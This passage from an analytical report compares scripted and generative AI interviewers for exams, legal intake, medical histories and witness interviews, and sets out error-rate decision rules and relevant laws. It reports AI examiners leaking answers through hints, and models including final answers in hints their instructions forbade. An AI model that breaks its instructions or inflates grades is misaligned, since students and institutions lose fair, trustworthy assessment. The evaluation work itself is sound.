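The New York prompt had a similar leak. If a student was lost, the agent was to say "Let's frame this as an A/B test. What's your control?" An A/B test compares two randomly chosen groups, and one of the five marking criteria was whether students could design such experiments, including the control. The question therefore gave away the method and one of its parts. Fortune (2026) also reports that the agent gave clues to students who stumbled. The marking prompt made allowances for stacked and reworded questions but had no rule for reducing credit after a clue.

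Challen and Zilles (2026), in *Scalable Conversational Assessment*, tried to keep the AI from giving away answers by splitting the work between two models. The evaluator receives the reference answer and the marking criteria. The interviewer, which writes to the student, receives only the conversation, the general goal and the evaluator's advice about what to ask next. Students get full credit for a point only if they raise it after a general prompt. They get partial credit if the interviewer has to ask about it specifically, and none if they just repeat what the interviewer said.

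Challen and Zilles tested the system on students simulated by another language model. At first, even the students meant to be ignorant knew too much, because the model's training had covered the real topic. The researchers therefore made up an ecological method, the Korvath Procedure, and gave each student a chosen amount of knowledge about it. After revisions, all 11 students got the intended grades, including six who tried to cheat or bluff, and the system passed 619 automatic checks.

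Eleven real students at the University of Illinois then made 41 attempts on other topics, which didn't count towards their course grades. The evaluator gave the top grade to 20 of the 40 attempts it graded. When a newer model, Claude Fable 5, read the complete transcripts without seeing the grades, it gave the top grade to only 2. The original model also disagreed with its own earlier grades about two-thirds of the time when it reread the transcripts, so the difference wasn't mainly due to one model being stricter. When grading during the conversation, the evaluator seems to have given students too much credit for points that the interviewer had drawn out of them. Two human examiners agreed on only 6 of 10 transcripts, so the stricter grades may not be right either.

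To find the cause, Challen and Zilles added a simulated student who knew everything but volunteered nothing and gave one fact per question. This student should have received the second-highest grade at most, but got the highest. The model answer was hidden from the interviewer, but the evaluator had put terms from it into its advice, and the interviewer had passed them on to the student.

### Measuring hints and difficulty

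A simple way to check whether an AI examiner's follow-up question gives away the answer is to search it for words from the model answer that the student hasn't used. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) used a similar method to check language models' hints for maths problems. A small model included the final number in up to 8% of its hints and a larger one in about 2%, although their instructions forbade it. Those models are old, and newer ones probably follow instructions better. Searching for a number is also easier than recognising a paraphrase. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) had a second model judge whether hints revealed too much. This could catch paraphrases, but the second model can also be wrong.

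Examiners could measure how much a hint helps by trying it on people. Suppose 30% of average students can answer "How would you find out whether the new page works?" and 60% can answer "What is your control group?" On the scale from the adaptive test, an average student has θ = 0, so

b = ln((1 − P) / P)

The question's difficulty is ln(0.7 / 0.3) = 0.85 without the hint and ln(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41 with it. The hint therefore makes the question easier by about 1.25, which is more than the gap between an average student and one who is better than 84% of the class. If one student answers correctly without the hint and another answers correctly with it, giving both the same mark ignores this large difference in difficulty.

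Test makers can measure the effect of a prewritten hint once and adjust the score for everyone who sees it, but they would have to estimate the effect of a generated hint for each new wording. An easier check would be to have experts rate the difficulty of the generated questions without seeing the answers or grades. If students with the same grade had faced questions of very different difficulty, the grades wouldn't be comparable.

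To test the whole examination, Sarne and colleagues propose examining students twice on the same program with newly generated questions. Any large difference between the two scores would come mostly from the questions or from chance, since the program and the student's knowledge of it would have barely changed. This is the most useful experiment for an appeals committee, and it requires no expert judgement about hints.

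### What follow-up questions reveal

Supporters of generated questions argue that a test may produce comparable scores but measure the wrong thing. At Bar-Ilan, automatic tests of the students' programs gave scores that were easy to compare but barely distinguished between students. On the second exercise, 99.4% of the programs scored at least 90, while the same students' oral scores ranged from 15 to 93. One student couldn't explain a break statement in their own code and claimed that the loop would keep running.

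On the third exercise, the oral scores also correlated with students' average grades in other courses (r = 0.42), whereas the reviewing model's scores for their programs had almost no correlation with those grades. This is good evidence that asking students about their work reveals something the finished work doesn't.

The Bar-Ilan study is much weaker evidence for follow-up questions, because its examiner hardly asked any. If a student attempted an answer, even a wrong one, the system scored it and moved on to another topic. In one published example, a student gave sensible reasons for keeping part of a program empty but missed the main technical one. The examiner gave the answer 3 out of 5 and didn't probe further. Moving on limits the hints students get, and the scores still tracked their other grades. The benefit may have come mostly from asking students about their own programs, which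 can partly be done with question templates.

The Illinois trial provides some evidence that follow-up questions help. An early version ended the conversation once a student had met most of the criteria, so capable students who gave a satisfactory first answer never got the questions they needed to earn the top grade. Challen and Zilles changed the rule so that the interviewer kept asking until the student had met every criterion or stopped improving. One of their simulated students knew the whole answer but began with a superficial version, and reached the top grade after prompts like "can you say more?", which a scripted interviewer could also use. In the walk-in clinic, follow-ups nearly always turned a poor answer into a satisfactory one, though software often failed to ask them.

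Generated follow-ups should be most useful when a student says something that no designer expected. For example, a student might defend an odd but clever decision that a scripted interviewer would probably treat as a mistake. It is unknown how often this happens or how much it changes grades. None of these trials compared generated follow-ups with a good set of scripted ones. Researchers could do this by giving all students the same opening questions about their own work, randomly assigning them to scripted or generated follow-ups, and comparing both sets of scores with those from a long interview by human experts.

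### Second-language speakers and candidates with disabilities

An oral examination can measure how quickly and smoothly someone talks. Wright and Ji (2026), in *AI has universities talking about oral assessment*, warn that universities may reward eloquence without teaching it. Hurst (2026), in *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence*, argues that marking fluency will penalize students who stammer.

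The New York examination gives some reason for this concern. Communication was one of its five marking criteria. The marking prompt included an instruction to ignore hesitation, but in the researchers' published example, a model lowered a student's communication mark to 2 out of 4 partly because of "severe disfluency". Nothing in the example suggests that this student had a speech disability, but the transcript of a student who did might have looked much the same.

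One international student in New York said the difficulty was sometimes expressing ideas in English under pressure rather than knowing the material. In the spring, the researchers added a live transcript so students could correct words the software had misheard, but the transcript doesn't give them more time to form a sentence. Some students with accommodations for anxiety found the AI less stressful than an ordinary examination. Ipeirotis and Rizakos didn't compare scores between groups of students, so nobody knows whether any group lost marks. They recommend adjustable time limits and speaking speed, an ungraded practice session and a typed alternative. NYU Stern's description of its current service distinguishes spoken sessions from other sessions, which suggests students can now type.

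Typing removes some of these problems. At Bar-Ilan, students could choose Hebrew or English, and the clock stopped while the model prepared a question. On the third exercise, the median score was 82 in English and 88 in Hebrew. Only 20 students chose English, and they had lower grades in other courses. After allowing for those grades, the researchers found no clear difference. But these results are weak evidence about second-language speakers, because English may have been the first language of some students who chose it.

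Longer typed answers also earned higher scores, with a correlation of about 0.4 on each exercise. This isn't necessarily unfair, since a fuller explanation is often better, but it could disadvantage people who write slowly because of a disability or because they are working in a second language. Bar-Ilan automatically gave students with an extra-time entitlement 19 minutes instead of 16, so they didn't have to explain their situation at the examination. Across all students, the researchers analyzed 461 sittings, and time ran out in 47 of them. They don't report scores or unfinished examinations separately for students with extra time, although the course's list of those students would make the comparison easy.

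## Rules for choosing the more predictable system

An institution choosing between a script and a language model has to consider what an error would do in its setting, as well as how often each system makes one. A student who gets an unfair question from an AI examiner can appeal, and staff can check the transcript, but a misleading question may permanently alter a witness's memory.

### How the settings differ

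| Setting | Can someone undo an error? | Would anyone notice it? | Does the interview alter the evidence? | How much do answers vary? | What would the person otherwise get? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police witness interview | Rarely | Rarely, without other evidence | Yes | A lot | A human interviewer, perhaps days later |
| Legal aid intake | Yes, until a deadline or hearing passes | Staff notice wrongful acceptances but not rejections | Hardly | A lot for the story, little for income | A long wait, or nothing |
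| Court information | Yes, until the person acts on it | Rarely | No | A lot | A webpage or helpline |
| Medical history | Usually, at the appointment | Often, if the doctor asks again | A little | A lot for symptoms, little for allergies | Questions from a busy doctor |
| Oral examination | Usually, on appeal | Only if someone checks | Yes, if a question gives a hint | A lot | A written exam or a short human one |
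| Mental health support | Not always | Rarely | It can change what users believe | A lot | Often nothing |

The harm an error does depends heavily on whether someone catches it in time. When a patient forgets to mention a medicine, the omission does almost no harm if her doctor asks about it ten minutes later, but it could lead to a dangerous prescription if nobody asks.

In most settings, a second interview can correct mistakes made in the first, because a tenant still has her eviction notice and a patient still has her pain. But a witness's memory is the evidence, and if the first interview adds a false detail to it, the witness may repeat that detail to a second interviewer. Similarly, once an examiner has given a student a hint, no later question can show whether the student would have thought of the answer alone.

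A script loses little where there are few possible answers, as with citizenship or allergies. It loses more when people tell a story.

Someone who would otherwise get no help may benefit even from a system that makes quite a few mistakes. This is a good reason to automate the interview, but it favours a language model over a script only if the model helps more people. People with no alternative also have nobody to correct what the software tells them, so a false statement can do them more harm.

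### The decision rule

Let *m* be the share of interviews with an omission error and *c* the share with a commission error. Let H_m and H_c be the average harm that one error of each kind does. The expected harm of an interview is then

mH_m + cH_c

A script is better if this total is lower for the script than for the generative system:

m_script H_m + c_script H_c < m_gen H_m + c_gen H_c

Rearranging gives

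(c_gen − c_script)H_c > (m_script − m_gen)H_m

The left side is the harm from the language model's extra commission errors, and the right side is the harm from the script's extra omissions.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 interviews, a script makes 300 omission errors and no commission errors, while a language model makes 100 omission errors and 50 commission errors. Choosing the script prevents 50 commission errors but adds 200 omission errors, so the script is better only if a commission error does more than four times as much harm as an omission error.

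To use this rule, a legal aid office only has to judge whether telling a tenant something false is more than four times as bad as failing to ask her something relevant. It doesn't need to assign a value to losing a home. People who disagree about the exact ratio may still agree that it is well above or below four.

Review by a professional can change the answer a great deal. Here are the same invented systems with different kinds of review:

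| What the reviewer catches | Extra omissions with the script | Extra commissions with the model | The script is better if a commission is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| 50% of omissions, 80% of commissions | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 90% of omissions, 80% of commissions | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 50% of omissions, no commissions | 100 | 50 | 2 |

If a reviewer finds false statements more easily than missing questions, the language model becomes more attractive and the threshold rises from four to ten. This may be usual in clinics, since the doctors overseeing AMIE reliably removed false details from its notes. But if the clinic also shows the doctor a list of essential questions the interview missed, she might catch 90% of the omissions. The model then loses most of its advantage, and the threshold drops to two.

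The last row applies when the damage happens during the interview. A detective can delete a false detail from a witness's statement but not from her memory. Likewise, a doctor may correct a note hours after the software told a patient that her chest pain was harmless. An institution should therefore count false statements that only the reviewer sees separately from those that the interviewee sees or hears.

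The example favors the script by assuming that it never makes commission errors. The scripted police chatbot did make them, by asking misleading questions. If the script made commission errors in 0.2% of interviews, choosing it would prevent only 30 commission errors, and the threshold would rise from four to about 6.7.

The calculation should also include people who give up. Suppose that, per 10,000 people, 200 more abandon the script than abandon the language model, and each suffers as much harm as one omission would cause. That adds the equivalent of 200 omissions to the script's harm and raises the threshold from four to eight. Trials of mental health chatbots have found little difference in drop-out between designs, but an institution should measure this for its own users.

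A more serious weakness of the rule is that it uses averages. A clinic should therefore separately estimate the rate and harm of dangerous omissions, such as never asking about blood thinners. Averages also hide which people the errors affect. If a script's 300 omissions mostly affect guarded or less articulate people, the clinic may have good reason to reject the script even if it causes slightly less total harm.

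### What testing can show

The rule needs a value for c_gen, and rare errors are hard to count. Suppose a clinic checks *n* interviews and finds no commission errors. If the true rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of this result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

| Interviews with no errors | Upper bound on the error rate |
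|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The model could therefore complete a hundred interviews without error and still have an error rate of 3%, six times the 0.5% in the example. At 3%, it would make 300 commission errors in 10,000 interviews, and the script would be better even if a commission error did slightly less harm than an omission.

The upper bound suits an institution that wants to be fairly sure it isn't making things worse. An institution that only wants to minimize expected harm should use its best estimate of the error rate, which is lower. If it considered every error rate equally likely before testing, its estimate after *n* interviews without an error would be 1/(n + 2), or about 1% after 100. In the example, using this estimate would still lower the threshold from four to two.

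Showing that errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 interviews would be expensive. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check a transcript, checking 30,000 takes 5,000 hours. Software could check them instead, but if it detected only half of the faulty interviews, the upper bound on the error rate would double to 6/n.

The test interviews must also resemble the real ones. A clinic that tests its system on calm English speakers learns much less about how the system will behave with a frightened patient typing in a second language.

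Scores from single attempts can make a model look more reliable than it is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants, and the models tried them repeatedly. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, and got every question right at least once in four tries. But when a model had to answer all the variants in a family correctly every time, these five passed an average of only 85.8% of the families.

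These errors don't seem to have been purely random. If a model makes random mistakes 3% of the time, its chance of getting four variants right on all four tries is

0.97¹⁶ ≈ 61%

The real figure was much higher, so the mistakes probably clustered in certain questions. When a clinic designs tests, repeating a successful interview will therefore probably reveal few mistakes. Changing the wording, the symptoms and the patient's manner is more likely to reveal them.

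The 85.8% isn't an estimate of how often an AI interviewer would succeed. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one model got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which a typed interview doesn't need. Their test also used single questions, whereas an interviewer must follow a whole conversation.

If a lawyer reads all 200 sentences of a system's script and none promises to win a case, the system can't make that promise to any user. At five minutes a sentence, the review would take her about 17 hours. Reading transcripts can't give the same assurance about a free-generation system, however many she reads, because the system could still make the promise in a later conversation.

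However, reading a script won't show how often people misunderstand a question or need one that isn't there, so offices also have to test the script to measure its omission rate. This rate is usually easier to measure because the errors are more common. If the true rate were 3%, an office would expect about nine omissions in 300 interviews, but it would need another source of the facts, such as a careful second interview, to find them.

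### Laws in December 2026

Most of the relevant laws restrict what a system does, regardless of how it produces its sentences. Some give scripted systems an advantage by excluding them from a definition.

| Law | Date | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed high-risk uses | Applies from 2 December 2027 | Use, but some scripted systems don't count as AI |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2028 | Use, with the same exception |
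| US and UK medical device rules | Already in force | Use, and changes to approved software |
| Illinois and Nevada laws on AI therapy | Enacted in 2025 | Use |
| Utah law on mental health chatbots | Enacted in 2025 | Generative designs |
| US state rules on practising law | Already in force | Use |

**The EU AI Act.** The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes duties on their providers and users, such as human oversight. The dates in the table come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and the first standard for high-risk systems came out only in October 2026. Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the EU mainly gave itself more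 time and that its changes to the Act were more cosmetic than real.

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists exam scoring among the high-risk uses. Under the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a grading system is high-risk if its marks count towards a final result, but not if it only gives feedback to help students learn. Having a teacher approve each mark doesn't by itself change the classification. An examination like the one in New York would therefore be high-risk in the EU, but an ungraded practice version probably wouldn't be.

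The European Commission also treats linked components as one system, so a university couldn't avoid the rules by having one model ask the questions and another mark the answers. But software that only suggests questions for a teacher to ask can qualify for an exemption, at least when the teacher is assessing whether a student is ready for a course. The Act bans most systems that infer emotions in education, so an AI examiner couldn't judge from a student's voice how anxious she was.

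The listed high-risk uses include emergency patient triage but not routine history-taking, though a history-taking tool could still be high-risk as a medical device. Systems that decide who is eligible for essential public services are high-risk if they are used by or on behalf of a public authority. The Commission's examples include healthcare and housing support but not legal aid. These examples aren't exhaustive, so a government legal aid agency's system might still be covered, but an independent charity's probably wouldn't be.

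Court chatbots that explain procedures and deadlines and tools for the parties' own lawyers both fall outside the category for systems that assist judges. For police, the listed uses include lie detectors and systems that assess the reliability of evidence. A chatbot that only takes a witness's account doesn't clearly fit either description, although a suggestive question could do lasting damage. These guidelines are still a draft. The consultation on them closed on 23 July 2026, according to the e-Assessment Association's *EU AI Act*.

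A system's design affects whether it meets the Act's definition of an AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude software that only follows fixed rules written by people, so a simple branching form is probably exempt. A retrieval-only system that uses a trained classifier is probably covered, even if people approved every sentence, because the classifier learned from data how to match the sentences.

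docassemble, the tool for legal interviews, is harder to place. It works backwards from a goal to find the next question, and the Commission includes "chaining" and deductive engines among its AI techniques. It also counts early medical expert systems as AI, yet elsewhere mentions "non-AI medical device expert systems". Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a legal commentary on an earlier draft, complained that the examples lacked an obvious logic and made the confusion about human-written rules worse. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

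American and British medical device rules cover software that its maker intends for diagnosis or treatment, whether or not it follows a script. A tool that tells a patient what illness she might have is much more likely to count as a device than one that only passes her answers to her doctor, which may fall outside the rules.

In the United States, the maker of a device cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Rewriting a scripted question or replacing a language model could be such a change. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to authorize a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker describes future changes and how it will test them. The maker can then make those changes without a new application each time.

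Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 also generally require an outside body to assess significant changes, except for the lowest-risk devices. In 2023 the British, American and Canadian regulators jointly published principles for change control plans, but these are only guidance. A good plan would suit a generative interviewer because it would specify which tests a new model must pass before patients use it.

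**AI therapy.** Illinois and Nevada both restrict what AI can be used for in therapy. In August 2025, Illinois barred therapists from letting AI make therapeutic decisions or hold therapeutic conversations with clients, but allowed it for administrative work. Using AI to take a psychiatric history might well break this rule, even if the AI gave no advice. Nevada's 2025 law prohibits companies from offering AI systems programmed to provide what would count as professional mental health care if a person provided it.

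Utah's 2025 law, by contrast, covers mental health chatbots that use generative AI and exempts those that provide only scripted output. The covered chatbots can still operate, but they must disclose that they are AI, and the law limits how their suppliers use personal data and advertising. This is the clearest case of a law that treats scripted and generative systems differently. It would have been a poor fit for Tessa, which changed from scripted to generative without its users' knowledge.

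**Practising law without a licence.** American states generally allow anyone to give legal information but only lawyers to give advice on a person's own case. A system that uses a fixed script can still break this rule. In 2007, a federal appeals court held that a business had practised law without a licence through its website (*In re Reynoso*). The website, which did not use a language model, asked bankrupt people questions and completed their court forms, including the choice of which property to protect.

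Texas exempts legal software from its rules on practicing law if the software carries a clear notice that it is not a substitute for a lawyer's advice. In England and Wales, anyone can give legal advice, and the law reserves only certain activities, such as conducting a court case, for authorised people. All these rules concern how a system is used, but a lawyer can more easily check in advance that a scripted system stays within them.

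### Four possible rules

Since the law mostly leaves the choice of design open, institutions need rules of their own.

One rule is to **use a script by default**, so that anyone who wants generated text, which nobody can read in advance, has to show that it is better. But this rule may also protect bad scripts. People don't complain about questions they never heard, so a script's omissions attract less attention than a false statement in a transcript, which can cause a scandal.

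Supporters could reply that the default applies only while evidence is missing, and that the institution should measure the script's omissions too. This is persuasive if the institution does measure them. Otherwise, the default could leave people with an inferior interview for years. The rule is easiest to defend for witnesses, whose memories nobody can restore, and hardest for a medical history that a doctor will soon go over with the patient.

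**Script only the critical questions.** Code asks about essential facts, such as blood thinners or a court date, and a language model handles everything else. This addresses models' tendency to skip topics. Suppose the fixed questions halve the model's omissions in the invented example, from 100 to 50 per 10,000 interviews. Fully scripted interviews would then have 250 more omissions than this mixed system and still prevent only 50 commissions, so the threshold would rise from four to five.

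This rule does not reduce errors of commission, because the model can ask every critical question and still tell the patient something false. It also requires designers to know which questions are critical, and they will miss some. They can add a question whenever reviewers find an important omission, but that does not prevent false statements. The rule is therefore sensible where a false statement would do limited harm, but inadequate for a witness interview, where one suggestive remark can make the rest of the interview unreliable.

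A language model can compose the questions, but anything the system tells the person about her situation should be approved text or come from a professional. This design is close to guardrailed AMIE, with a prewritten emergency message added. It keeps the generated follow-up questions but removes the generated statements that people are most likely to act on.

A question can also plant a detail or give away an answer, and a second model checking for this would miss some cases. In a clinic, this rule is usually still a good compromise because the doctor can ask again, which limits the damage. The problem is much more serious for witnesses and graded examinations, where the question itself can change what the interview is supposed to measure.

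**An institution should use a generative interviewer only after a comparative trial.** The trial would randomly assign people to a good script or a generative system, then compare omissions, false statements and what later happens to the people interviewed. This would supply evidence that studies of legal intake, medical histories and examinations mostly lack. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between omission rates of 3% and 1%, the trial would need about 770 people in each group. A small legal charity could not run a trial that large, but a large hospital could, since the trial of the Chinese chatbot PreA analyzed results from 2,069 patients.

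Even a successful trial might miss rare errors of commission. If 770 generated interviews contained none, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 0.4%. The model may also be obsolete by the time the results come out, and in the meantime people who could have had a better interview will have had the scripted one.

The rule is workable if institutions share the cost and freeze the model during the trial, as PreA's developers did. The institutions should also agree beforehand on a smaller set of tests that any replacement must pass. Those tests can catch a large decline, though they won't prove the new model is as good as the old one. Several legal aid offices could run one trial together, but each would still have to check the system against its own eligibility rules.

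If a trial shows that the generative system is better, an institution needs a reason to keep the script. One possible reason is that the trial was too small to rule out a rare but disastrous error. The institution should then state how harmful that error would be and how many more omissions it would accept to avoid it.
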